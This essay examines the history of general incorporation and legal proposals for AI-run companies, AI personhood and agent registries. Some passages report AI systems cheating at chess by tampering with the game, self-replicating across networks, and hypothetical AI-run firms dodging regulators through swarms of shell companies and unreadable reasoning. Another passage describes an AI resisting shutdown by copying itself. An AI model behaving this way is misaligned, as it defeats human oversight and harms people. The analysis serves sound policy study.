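Louis Brandeis, who had once urged Gompers to incorporate his unions, made the historical argument as a Supreme Court justice in *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933). The case arose from a Florida law that charged shops an annual licence fee, with higher rates for chains. A chain of fifteen shops paid $10 for each if all were in one county, but $15 for each if one was across the county line. The majority struck down the higher rate because it considered the county line arbitrary, though it accepted that fees could rise with the number of shops.

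Brandeis (1933), in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis*, would have let Florida charge corporations the higher rate too. His premise was that doing business as a corporation is a privilege, which a state may grant or withhold as it sees fit. A corporation that thought the rate too high could leave. He wrote that corporations had become so common that Americans treated the privilege as "inherent in the citizen" and put up with its evils as a necessary part of civilized life.

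Legislatures once commonly refused to incorporate businesses, long after they were freely incorporating churches, schools and charities. Brandeis listed their fears: that corporations would encroach on individual liberty and opportunity, subject labour to capital, create monopolies, and absorb wealth that would never pass to heirs because corporations do not die. These fears remained when legislatures adopted general incorporation laws. They adopted them because businesses' demand for charters had become too strong to resist, and because people believed that safeguards applying to everyone would avoid the scandals of special charters.

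For decades, general incorporation laws contained safeguards. They capped a corporation's capital and debts, confined it to certain kinds of business, and usually limited its term to twenty, thirty or fifty years. Many required founders or directors to live in the state. Corporations generally could not own shares in one another, which ruled out holding companies.

According to Brandeis, the leading industrial states removed these limits because they had become futile, not because legislators thought them undesirable. Founders could incorporate in a state with looser laws, and smaller states such as New Jersey and Delaware competed for the fees. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," he wrote. By his figures, two hundred corporations, not counting banks, controlled about a quarter of the national wealth by the early 1930s, and a few hundred people dominated those corporations.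 Shareholders had lost control to managers and could do much less to curb misuse. He called the result a "Frankenstein monster which states have created by their corporation laws".

If Brandeis is right that legislatures dropped the old limits because neighbouring states had dropped theirs, the success of general incorporation cannot show that the limits were unnecessary. A legislature that drops a rule for that reason has not found out whether the rule worked. But the fact that people still feared companies does not show that their fear was justified, and Brandeis was defending a tax, not weighing the gains from large companies against the harm. He also described the general laws as partly "an expression of the desire for equality of opportunity", which is the main argument on the other side.

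He also complained that too few people controlled too much, whereas the present critics fear companies that no person controls. His account supports their general warning about competition between jurisdictions, but the argument for requiring a responsible human needs other grounds.

### Companies with nobody to imprison

Company law has so far been able to assume that people stand behind every company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that corporations are separate legal persons, but responsibility for them remains tied to identifiable humans, who can suffer when the corporation breaks the law. Rhee argues more generally, in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, that no person or entity should run a firm unless the law can impose duties on it and hold it accountable for its conduct.

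A paper by Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, examines what might happen if AI ran a company with no accountable human. They call such a company a "machine corporation", or M-corp. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports their argument that the worst an M-corp can face is a fine or dissolution. It can therefore break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. A human manager makes the same calculation but must also consider the chance of prison.

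Suppose an illegal scheme would earn $1 million and carries a one-in-five chance of a $3 million fine. The expected fine is $600,000, so a company that considers only money will go ahead, but a manager who might spend five years in prison may decide against it. Legislators could raise the fine above $5 million so that the expected fine exceeds the gain, but this deters the company only if a court can collect the money. A company with only $500,000 has an expected loss of at most $100,000, however large the fine.

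Fines can therefore do some of the work of prison when companies have enough money and cannot hide it. Hoel and Aguirre's main scenario is one in which they can. Thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already permits decentralized autonomous organizations, bodies that run partly or wholly through software and usually keep their records on a blockchain. The companies do business in the United States or the European Union. When regulators pursue one of them, the group does three things:

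1. It files a large number of court challenges at once.
2. It moves any assets that the regulators could reach to sister companies.
3. It forms new companies to hold those assets.

Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one person gets past a computer network's defences by running many false identities. A network can delete a false identity when it finds one, but a registered company has legal rights and can defend itself in court.

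People can already divide a business among many companies, as the taxi owner in *Walkovszky* allegedly did. But they have to pay lawyers and managers, any of whom might make a mistake or talk to the police. Hoel and Aguirre's scenario assumes that AI agents could do this work cheaply and without a human accomplice. It also assumes that banks would open accounts for the new companies and that courts would not freeze the whole group's assets together. The scenario describes a possible weakness in the law but does not estimate how often anyone would exploit it.

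Proving a crime would also be difficult. A corporation's guilt often depends on what its employees intended, and an M-corp has no employees to question. Evidence of intent would be in the agents' reasoning logs, which could run to millions or billions of documents. Investigators can use software to search that many documents, but it may be a bigger problem if they cannot read the logs at all. Some AI developers are training models to reason in forms that humans find harder to follow, which researchers call "neuralese".

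### What Hoel and Aguirre would require

The central demand is that every company formed or operating in a jurisdiction have at least one identifiable human who actually controls it and is responsible for what it does. Several additional measures support this requirement.

- A national registry would give each AI agent an identifier, like a car's licence plate, that leads to a human supervisor.
- The law would ban AI reasoning that people cannot read.
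- Developers who build opaque agents would bear more of the liability for the harm those agents cause.
- The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, would update its rules so that banks cut off M-corps.

An A-corp would also have an identified human owner, but that owner could leave the agents to run the business. Hoel and Aguirre want a human in control. The two approaches are compatible, since a legislature could require both a human controller and a company with money to lose.

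The registry would reach further than any incorporation law, because it would cover agents that never form a company. It would also be harder to enforce, because people can start an agent without going through the state, so the registry would depend on cloud providers, banks and other businesses to turn unregistered agents away.

The banking proposal deals with companies formed abroad. If every bank had to identify the human who controls a company before opening its account, an M-corp from the Marshall Islands would have trouble receiving ordinary payments from American customers, whatever its home law allowed. It could still trade in cryptocurrency with anyone willing to accept it.

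California has already adopted a narrower rule. Under a law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. But the law does not ensure that the defendant can pay. If the user is an M-corp with no money, the victim gains little from suing it and may have to prove a case against the developer instead.

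### Harari's warning about an "AI state"

Yuval Noah Harari is concerned with power as well as crime. He replied in the *Financial Times* to Milei, who had offered the Dutch East India Company as a model for Argentina. His reply was titled "We should not grant legal personhood to AI agents", according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026).

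Harari (2026), in *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, the Italian translation, agrees with Milei that limited liability was one of history's most important inventions and that non-human corporations could create enormous wealth. But he points out that such companies could also hire people, sue them and give money to political campaigns, with no human making the decisions. He cites a Palisade Research experiment in which models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek played chess against a strong program and often cheated by tampering with the game when they were about to lose. Harari asks readers to imagine AIs competing in business that could tamper with the readers' country in the same way.

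Human chief executives want their companies to succeed, he argues, but they care more about their own freedom and are afraid of prison. An AI chief executive would have no life outside the company. If it faced bankruptcy, it "would presumably be willing to do anything to avoid that fate", according to the English text quoted in *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (O'Connell, 2026).

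Harari then uses Milei's precedent to argue against him. The Dutch East India Company made Amsterdam rich, but in 1619 it burned the port of Jayakarta and built Batavia in its place as the capital of an Asian empire. Historians call the company a company-state, because it governed people for the benefit of its shareholders. Harari warns that Buenos Aires might become the new Batavia. He thinks a country that recognizes AI-run companies could become "an AI state", whose people live under non-human corporations and find it even harder to rebel.

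The example shows that a company with legal rights can acquire the powers of a government. Human officers ran the Dutch company throughout, so it does not show that a human in charge would prevent this. O'Connell adds that the company slaughtered the people of the Banda Islands for resisting its demand that they trade only with it. He accepts Harari's fear as reasonable but thinks Harari overlooks how far corporations already behave as non-human intelligences, pursuing profit regardless of the harm to human life. On this evidence, naming a human controller is useful only if a court can and will punish that person, and the islanders had no such court.

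Milei replied that the law already punishes corporations without jailing them. According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over 'non-human companies' as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, he argued that bankruptcy, confiscation and forced liquidation could deter an AI agent that valued its survival or resources. He added that an agent able to calculate consequences precisely might be more cautious than a person. He also said that people exploit loopholes too, and nobody abolishes corporations for that reason.

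Harari and Milei disagree about what an AI facing bankruptcy would do, but both assume it would share the company's fate. It might not, because a court that dissolves a company does not delete the software that ran it, and the same agents may be running other companies. In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, the agents would lose one registration and any assets they had failed to move. Milei's answer works better for an agent tied to a single well-funded company, but an agent that wanted to escape punishment would have good reason to avoid that position.

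### The Future of Life Institute's case

Aguirre's organization opposes legal personhood for AI altogether. Brakel (2026) explains its position in *Should AIs be people too?*, beginning with the arguments for personhood. Some people think AI systems may be able to suffer and that rights would protect them. Others argue that personhood would settle who pays when an AI causes harm that no human intended.

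Brakel replies that personhood would let companies avoid paying. A firm could set up an AI entity, have it take risks the firm would not take itself, and let it fail when something went wrong. Companies already use subsidiaries this way, a comparison Brakel makes himself. The problem therefore comes from limited liability as much as from AI, and a legislature could reduce it by making the parent firm liable.

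His second objection is that AI systems can be copied. Democracies can give each person one vote because nobody can mass-produce people. Someone could copy an AI system thousands or millions of times overnight, and all the copies would have nearly the same interests. If they had a right to free speech, they could flood public debate and bring lawsuits against even modest rules, such as a duty to label AI-generated content. This is a strong argument against political rights for AI, but a weaker one against the right to own property or make contracts, which a legislature can grant without granting political rights.

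Brakel also contrasts AI agents with corporations, "whose every decision can be traced back to an identifiable human director". This overstates how traceable corporate decisions are, because owners have long used shell companies to prevent anyone from tracing decisions to them. A rule requiring an identifiable human would in some cases hold AI-run companies to a higher standard than officials now achieve with ordinary ones.

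As evidence of public support, Brakel cites a June 2026 poll of registered voters by the news service Center Square and the pollster Noble Predictive Insights. 77% said AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The margin is large, but voters were choosing between treating AI as a tool and making it eligible for rights, so someone who chose the first could still be content for a company to let AI run its business.

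### State laws that deny AI legal personhood

Several American states have legislated on the same choice. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). According to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, these laws prevent any government body from recognizing AI as a legal person.

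Tennessee appears to be the fourth. Its legislature passed a bill in April 2026, by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. According to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), the bill excludes AI from the legal meaning of "human being", "life" and "natural person". The same site's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, but the Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in late June.

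The Regulatory Review also listed pending bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) quotes Ohio's House Bill 469, which would forbid giving an AI system "the status of person or any form of legal personhood". The bill would also forbid considering such a system conscious or self-aware.

Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, wanted to stop companies from escaping blame. According to the Kiowa County Press's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he told reporters that the maker of a self-driving car might otherwise say the AI had caused a crash. The bill seems to have failed. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that the state still had almost no AI rules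 and that Maynard hoped to revive some of his ideas.

These laws stop an AI system from becoming a person in its own right, but an M-corp does not need its agent to be one. The woman with the online shop can still form a limited liability company in Idaho and leave an agent to run it. The company is the legal person, and no official has given the agent any legal status. Ohio's wording would not cover this arrangement, because the state has granted legal personhood to a company and not to an AI system. Tennessee's definition of a "natural person" is even less relevant, since no company is a natural person.

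Yampolskiy (2018) had already pointed out this gap in *Human Indignity*, arguing that people could use existing corporate law to give AI agents legal personhood. Ehrett sees a similar gap in free speech law. When the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024, the company's lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects speech, "not just human speakers". Ehrett thinks treating an AI's output as its company's own speech may be the cleanest route to AI personhood in practice.

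The bans could still matter if a legislature created a special type of company for AI, with no human owner or manager. A court might have to decide whether such a company amounted to "any form of legal personhood" for the AI. But to control an ordinary company run by software, a legislature would have to regulate the company itself, for example by requiring a human with the power to overrule its agents.

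### Paid and powerless controllers

An M-corp can evade such a requirement by paying someone to fill the role. One person might lend his name to four hundred companies for a monthly fee, sign whatever their agents send him and know nothing about their business. Hoel and Aguirre concede that they have not worked out how to prevent this. They also leave open how far one jurisdiction can restrict companies formed in another.

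Argentina's bill on AI-run companies shows how easily a company could end up with no human who effectively answers for it. Milei wrote in an article that human shareholders would be optional, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. The victim of an AI-run company would therefore have somebody to sue. But a representative can sign documents without controlling anything, and a victim could recover little from a promoter who owns nothing.

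One response is to make the named human liable to imprisonment for the company's crimes. Fewer people would then take the job for a small fee, and those who did would have reason to ask what the company was doing. But some desperate or reckless people would still accept, and punishing them might not change the company's behaviour. Prison deters human managers because they can be jailed for their own decisions. An agent that runs a company can hire another person to take the job if the first is jailed.

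That is why Hoel and Aguirre ask that the named person have real control. A regulator could test for it by asking the controller to halt the company's agents, produce its accounts or explain a recent decision, a test the man with four hundred companies would soon fail. A legislature could also limit how many companies one person may answer for, which would make large networks of sister companies more expensive to staff. Neither measure would catch every false controller, but each would make evasion harder than signing a name.

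An honest controller may also have little control in practice, since nobody can approve ten thousand decisions a day. The head of a large company doesn't approve every sale, but the law can still hold her responsible for the systems she set up and the warnings she ignored. A similar standard for AI-run companies would punish careless supervision without making the controller answer for every unexpected outcome. Some harm would still be no human's fault, and its victims would need insurance or a company with assets to compensate them.

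### Whether rights for AI would make humans safer

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who later proposed the A-corp with Arbel, object to the premise that AI should remain only a tool. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* considers an advanced system whose goals differ from its developer's. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an interview on an AI research podcast, Salib explains that a developer who discovers the difference will switch the system off or retrain it, and either would defeat the system's current goals. The system therefore has a reason to resist or to copy itself to another computer, and because the law treats it as property, it has no lawful way to protect its interests.

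Humans who expect resistance have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They think that giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries would change these incentives. An AI and humans could then make many small bargains, and a side that attacked would lose what it stood to gain from later ones. A bare right not to be mistreated would achieve much less, because it would give neither side anything to trade.

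The argument applies to systems that can threaten people and are patient enough to value future trade. Nobody has tested it on such a system. It also assumes that trade stays more valuable to the AI than taking what it wants, which may stop being true as the AI grows more powerful.

A legislature could grant these rights through a company and keep the power to take them away. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) distinguishes humans, whose basic rights a state must recognize, from corporations, which a state creates and can dissolve. On that reasoning, a state can already shut down an AI-run company by dissolving it. The difficulty, as with Milei's argument, is that dissolving the company may not affect its agents and sister companies.

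The conflict with Hoel and Aguirre is over how secure an AI's position should be. They want a human to be able to stop an agent at any time, and that human could also take back whatever the agent had earned. An agent that expected this would gain little from keeping its bargains. If the human needed a court's permission first, the agent could rely on its contracts more, but the human would be slower to stop it in an emergency.

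## The case that corporations are the wrong precedent

Supporters of open registration and supporters of a responsible human draw opposite lessons from the history of incorporation, but both assume that the history applies to AI agents. Written out as premises, the argument for open registration runs:

1. Around 1800, people who wanted a corporation needed a legislature or the Crown to approve that particular corporation.
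2. During the nineteenth century, legislatures replaced individual approval with fixed conditions that almost anyone could meet.
3. The change did more good than harm.
4. AI agents and AI-run companies resemble corporations in the respects that produced this result.
5. Legislatures should therefore let anyone create them on fixed conditions.

People who want tighter control reverse the third premise. They say the move to general incorporation did serious harm once the conditions lapsed, and conclude that legislatures should not repeat it. Both arguments rely on the fourth premise, that agents resemble corporations. If agents differ from corporations in the respects that mattered, the history supports neither side, whether general incorporation turned out well or badly. The resemblance might also hold for a company that agents run but not for the agents themselves.

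### Software that runs without permission

In *Dartmouth College*, Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) argues that law constitutes corporations but merely recognizes human beings, who exist whatever a legislature decides. It adds that no legislature can declare a river into or out of existence. A running AI agent likewise exists whether or not the state has registered it.

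This objection assumes that people without a charter could not do what a corporation did. England between 1720 and 1825 provides a test, because Parliament not only withheld charters but also prohibited ventures from acting as corporations or issuing transferable shares without legal authority. It did this through the Bubble Act, passed during the speculation in South Sea Company shares. One of the first people the act obstructed was Morice, a London merchant who wanted to raise money from the public for a slave-trading company. According to *‘Mr Morice is said to appear at the head’*, a study of the project, he asked five of the city's best-known lawyers to find a loophole. They suggested several ways to structure the company, but he soon gave up. Lawyers eventually got around the act by developing the unincorporated company, but this took decades.

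Such a company rested on a document called a deed of settlement, and usually worked like this:

1. The founders wrote a deed that described the business, divided its capital into shares and set rules for directors and meetings.
2. Investors signed the deed, which bound them to one another by contract.
3. Trustees took legal ownership of the company's property and held it for the shareholders' benefit.
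4. A shareholder who wanted to leave sold the shares, and the buyer signed the deed.

The shareholders were still partners in law, but the trust gave them much of what a charter would have. Because the trustees owned the property, a shareholder's death or personal debts did not threaten it. Directors could also include a term in the company's contracts limiting the other party's claims to the company's funds. In *The Common Law Corporation*, Morley (2016) argues that trusts provided limited liability, tradable shares and standing in court, and that historians have therefore overrated the corporate form. The legal historian F. W. Maitland had made a milder claim in *The Unincorporate Body*, where he called this branch of trust law "a supplement for the law of corporations".

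The milder claim fits the evidence better. A clause in a contract bound only the people who had agreed to it, so a stranger run over by the company's wagon could still pursue the shareholders for everything they owned. Lawsuits were also awkward, because a claim by or against a partnership generally had to name every partner, and there might be hundreds. The Anderton Carrying Company, which moved goods between Liverpool and the Staffordshire Potteries, had a deed of settlement from 1836 and a capital of £80,000 in 4,000 shares. It still needed a private act of Parliament, the *Anderton Carrying Company Act 1843*, to regulate legal proceedings by or against it. A London tugboat company sought the power to sue and be sued through the *Shipowners' Towing Company Act 1847*. The owners of these companies would hardly have paid for private acts if trustees could already do everything necessary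 in court.

Parliament repealed the relevant part of the Bubble Act in 1825 and, in the same act, gave the Crown wider powers over charters. The member who proposed repeal wanted the law to distinguish "fair dealers" from people with "improper views", according to UK Parliament's record of the debate. Once registration was easy, Parliament used the *Joint Stock Companies Act 1856* to prohibit more than twenty people from trading as partners unless they registered or had a charter, letters patent or private act, with an exception for some mines. If a firm broke this rule, a creditor could sue any one of the partners for all the firm's debts.

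The English companies weaken the objection. Parliament could not stop people from pooling their money and trading, even when it tried, but it could make the courts more or less useful to them and make them liable for debts if they refused to register. A legislature could likewise refuse to enforce unregistered agents' contracts and make their users pay for any harm. But the 1856 penalty worked on people whose houses and savings an English court could reach. If nobody can identify an agent's user, a court has no such property to seize, and an agent that needs only computing power may never need to enforce a contract.

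### A workforce that can refuse

A corporation cannot falsify an invoice unless somebody agrees to do it. The clerk may refuse, the accountant may report it to the police, and the director may be imprisoned. Hoel and Aguirre focus on prison in their argument about M-corps, but the loss of employees who could refuse to commit fraud or report it may matter as much.

If a fraud needs the help of forty employees, any one of them might report it. Forty instances of one AI model are likely to respond to the same instruction in much the same way, so if one agrees to help, the others probably will too. This uniformity could also make a company safer, since a model that reliably refused to commit fraud would refuse in all forty jobs. The outcome depends on how well the developer trained the model, and a company's owner can choose a model that refuses less.

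Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, a draft book chapter, explains why corporate personality does not justify personality for AI. Lawyers have explained the corporation in three ways:

- On the aggregate theory, "the corporation" is shorthand for an arrangement among people. An AI system is not such an arrangement, so the theory gives it no support.
- On the fiction and concession theories, the state makes a corporation by an act of will. A state could do the same for an AI system, but this does not give it a reason to.
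- On the realist theory, a corporation acquires interests and an identity of its own. This comes closest to supporting AI personality, but Chesterman notes that theorists like it more than judges and legislators do.

He thinks the analogy fails because corporations are groups of humans whose decisions can be traced to human agents and shareholders. An AI system is a human product whose actions even its makers may be unable to explain. Like Brakel, he fears that legal personality would help people escape responsibility. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. A manufacturer could then direct victims to sue the robot, which would have no assets to pay them.

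Chesterman also thinks commerce does not need the new status. Software already makes contracts for people under laws such as the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and when it errs, the law treats the mistake as the user's. He would strengthen existing law by requiring traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security to cover possible harm. For the longer term he describes several options, including a criminal ban on self-replicating machines and an "agency status" that would let trading or logistics systems act for people but never in their own name. He thinks most legal systems could give AI legal personality but do not have to, and that all should refrain for now.

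Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, replies that gaps in responsibility already exist, because some harm cannot be satisfactorily attributed to the developer, the operator or the user. Brensing proposes limited legal personhood for AI systems as a practical tool for dealing with such harm, whether or not the systems are conscious. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* suggests that a judge could discipline an AI system with legal personhood by barring it from computing power.

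These replies show that an AI person could have assets for a court to seize, but not that it would have enough to pay its victims. Somebody has to put money into it first, and a legislature that can require this can also require the developer or user to carry insurance. Chesterman therefore has the stronger argument about giving an AI system legal personality in its own right.

His argument is much weaker against AI-run companies with human owners. He accepts that legislatures could create corporate structures for AI systems, provided that any limit on liability is transparent and subject to the usual rules. The A-corp is one such structure, and its owners could pay damages or, in a serious case, go to prison. It would still lack a human clerk who could refuse to carry out an order.

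### Agents that make more agents

Copying an agent requires none of the founders or capital that a nineteenth-century corporation needed, and some agents can now do it unaided.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues created RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test the skills an AI would need to copy itself and keep the copies running. They tested five leading models and found no credible threat, although the models succeeded at many components and were improving rapidly. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes an experiment, reported by Anthropic in October 2026, in which researchers gave an openly available model a network of eight computers and made breaking into each one trivial. The model spread to all eight in four of five trials. Each generation left notes for the next, and later generations got the model working on new hardware between 61% and 84% of the time, up from 45%. Real networks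 are harder to enter, so the experiment is better evidence of what an agent can do after a break-in than of how often a break-in would succeed.

Copying makes it harder to establish who answers for an agent. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, points out that property law depends on tracing things to their owners. Under the rule of accession, a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf, and by the same reasoning the owner of an agent would own its copies. But the rule can't identify a copy's owner when nobody can trace the copy to the original. Courts can give abandoned property, such as a boat, to a new owner who wants it, but few people will claim an agent that owes damages.

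*Law at the Speed of AI* adds that delay makes the problem worse. If a legislature waits several years before requiring registration, agents created in the meantime will have no record of who made them or what authority they had. Their copies will be equally untraceable, and registering them later cannot recover the missing history. The paper therefore proposes registering every agent before its first act. A policy written in advance would state whether the agent may copy itself, for what purpose, how many times and on which machines. Each copy would have its own entry under its parent's and could have no more authority than the parent.

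Copies can refer decisions to the responsible human faster than anyone can review them, so the system would also stop further copying when the review queue grew too long. An agent could not approve a request from a copy it had made.

Like the A-corp's tokens, this register would restrain agents only where someone checked it. The paper concedes that the scheme would not stop anyone from running a freely downloadable model on hardware outside the system. The unincorporated companies of the eighteenth century also operated without registration, but their shareholders could not double in number overnight, and a court could question them.

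The best answer to the objection is that copying an agent does not copy its company. Each new company needs a new filing, and the state can make that filing as expensive as it likes. Kevin Werbach's proposal, also described in *Law at the Speed of AI*, borrows this approach from corporate law. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier. A standard tier would record its function and responsible deployer in return for legal protections, and the highest tier would require a surety bond, a third party's guarantee that money will be available for claims. If a legislature adapted the idea and required a $50,000 bond from every AI-run company, ten thousand companies would need guarantees worth $500 million, however quickly their agents could complete the forms.

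The bond would restore some of the cost that copying removes, but only for each company, and one company could still direct a million instances. Requiring a bond for each instance would mean officials had to find and count the instances, which they could not do from a company register.

### Companies that software may already control

The comparison with 1800 also suggests that legislatures have yet to decide whether software may run a company without a human owner. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks existing American law already allows it. He first made the argument in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), after Bitcoin had made it easier for software to hold and spend money without a bank. His method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are its "members" and whose internal rules are in a private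 contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder files the usual papers to create an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement that commits it to whatever the software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company the computers that run the software and any intellectual property in it.
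4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company without members.

The last step is the doubtful one. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after ninety consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can replace. New York's statute, which he quotes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), allows 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". On Bayern's reading, the agreement could specify a period of centuries.

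Matthew Scherer disagrees with Bayern in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so he argues that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. He also takes the statute's reference to a manager as "him or her" as a strong sign that legislators had humans in mind, and he thinks courts would reject Bayern's result as absurd.

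Bayern answers that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the statute expressly provides for companies with no members. The pronoun is weak evidence because companies have managed other companies for decades. Virginia goes further than New York by letting founders create an LLC before it has any members, with no default time limit.

Bayern has the better reading of the definition, but a court could still conclude that no legislature meant to allow a company that would never again have a member. The court could reach that conclusion while accepting both a grace period, which gives heirs time to take over after a sole owner dies, and companies formed without members, which lawyers keep ready for later clients.

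Bayern doubts that a court would have a good occasion to do this. He imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that the robot controls the company and sue. It is unclear what legal wrong they have suffered. If the court undid the sale, it would have to decide whether the seller got the house back and also kept the money. Even a dissolved company continues to exist while somebody settles its affairs, which can take years.

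He also offers alternatives in which the LLC always has a member. The founder can create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then withdraw from both. Delaware stops corporations from voting shares held in a circle like this, but LLC statutes usually have no such rule. Or the founder can pay a thousand scattered strangers a small sum each to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay twenty to vote against everything. Scherer appears to accept that the statutes do not prevent such arrangements.

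The legal opening for AI managers is mainly in LLC law. Rhee observes in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* that a corporation's managers must be human, while another legal person may manage a noncorporate firm. Rhee would keep that distinction and allow AI managers only in private, noncorporate firms, because corporations can do more damage. But Reyes (2021) reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several states have changed their business laws to accommodate companies run entirely by computer code.

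If even one state accepts Bayern's method, it will matter elsewhere, because under the internal affairs rule courts apply the law of a company's home state to its internal governance. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018) adds that companies can easily move to a more permissive jurisdiction.

Bayern says, however, that legislators could repeal the provisions he relies on. A rule that every LLC must always have a human member would end both the memberless company and the circular pair, but it would not stop the thousand powerless members or a founder who gave a false name. Preventing those would require a test of who actually controls the company, of the kind Hoel and Aguirre want.

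### What remains of the comparison

The comparison fails for starting and copying agents. Agents do not need the state to create them, and a copy needs neither founders nor capital, so the results of general incorporation are poor evidence of what would happen if anyone could start any agent. The history of English unincorporated companies supports a more modest conclusion, that a government can put pressure on unregistered businesses by controlling their access to courts and making their backers liable, if it can find them.

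For AI-run companies, the objections about state creation and copying only narrow the comparison, because the state still creates each company and can require capital or a bond first. The objection about people defeats the comparison when no human answers for the company, since nineteenth-century corporations always had people a court could reach. The precedent still applies if a human owner or controller is answerable, but it has to account for the absence of employees who might have refused instructions.

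Bayern's argument does not refute the comparison, because modern LLC law grew out of general incorporation, and a company without members, if courts accept it, would be one of the results. But a legislature that wanted to allow AI-run companies only on special terms would also have to amend its ordinary company law. Otherwise, founders could avoid those terms by forming an LLC.

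## Why legislatures stopped approving corporations one by one, and what happened to the numbers

The reason legislatures stopped approving corporations one by one determines whether that history counts against approving AI-run companies the same way. If legislators had been giving charters to friends, a committee that admits AI-run companies might do the same. If they could not keep up with the applications, the main difficulty today is the number of agents, even if the officials are honest. If they gave up approval only to keep businesses from moving to another state, their decision is poor evidence that approval had failed.

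Historians and economists have defended each of these explanations and a fourth, that a debt crisis turned voters against the old system. They are often explaining different events. Most states passed a general incorporation law years or decades before banning special charters, and what caused one step may not have caused the other.

### Favouritism and New York's banks

Lamoreaux and Novak, in *Introduction*, trace American distrust of corporations to monarchs and early state legislatures that gave charters to their political favourites. By the 1830s President Andrew Jackson's supporters were attacking special charters as privileges for the few. Banks were an easy target because a charter let a bank's owners issue paper money with little competition.

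New York's 1821 constitution required the votes of two-thirds of each house to grant a charter, a rule meant to make charters harder to obtain. Butler (1985), in *Nineteenth-Century Jurisdictional Competition in the Granting of Corporate Privileges*, quotes a constitutional historian who thought such a rule made the scandals worse, because promoters had to buy more votes. Martin Van Buren's Democratic organization, the Albany Regency, dominated state politics for much of this period and used bank charters to reward its allies. In 1837 a financial panic led banks across the country to stop exchanging their notes for coin. The rival Whigs won the state assembly that autumn, and the legislature passed a free banking act in April 1838.

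Under the act, anyone with enough capital could open a bank:

1. The founders deposited government bonds or mortgages with the state comptroller.
2. The comptroller gave them banknotes of matching value, which the bank could lend.
3. If the bank later refused to pay coin for a note, the comptroller sold the securities and paid the people who held its notes.

Legislators no longer had to judge the applicants, because the collateral was supposed to protect the public no matter who ran the bank. That worked only if the collateral was sound. Michigan, which had passed a similar act a year earlier, accepted mortgages on overvalued land, and most of its new banks soon failed.

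*The Political Economy of Corporate Charters* (Cohn 2010) summarizes the economic historian John Wallis's explanation, which centres on the trade in charters. Wallis calls this trade systematic corruption. Politicians restrict entry to a business, let their supporters have the resulting profits, and rely on those supporters to stay in power, all of which can happen without bribes. A general incorporation law ends the arrangement because politicians can't reward supporters with a charter that anyone can get.

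This better explains why outsiders wanted reform than why legislators agreed to it. Democratic control does not account for the timing by itself either. The Democrats campaigned against privilege, but Hilt found that they controlled both houses in only 48 per cent of cases when a state adopted a general law.

### The debts of the 1840s

Legislators in the 1820s and 1830s were under pressure to build canals, railways and banks, but a general tax to pay for a canal in one county angered voters in the others. Legislatures avoided such taxes through what Cohn, following Wallis, calls taxless finance. They chartered a corporation, borrowed money to invest in it, and expected dividends and charter fees to cover the interest. Taxpayers would pay only if the project failed. By the 1830s taxes on bank capital supplied more than half of Massachusetts's revenue. In 1841 the states owed $198 million,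 of which $170 million had gone into banks, canals and railways.

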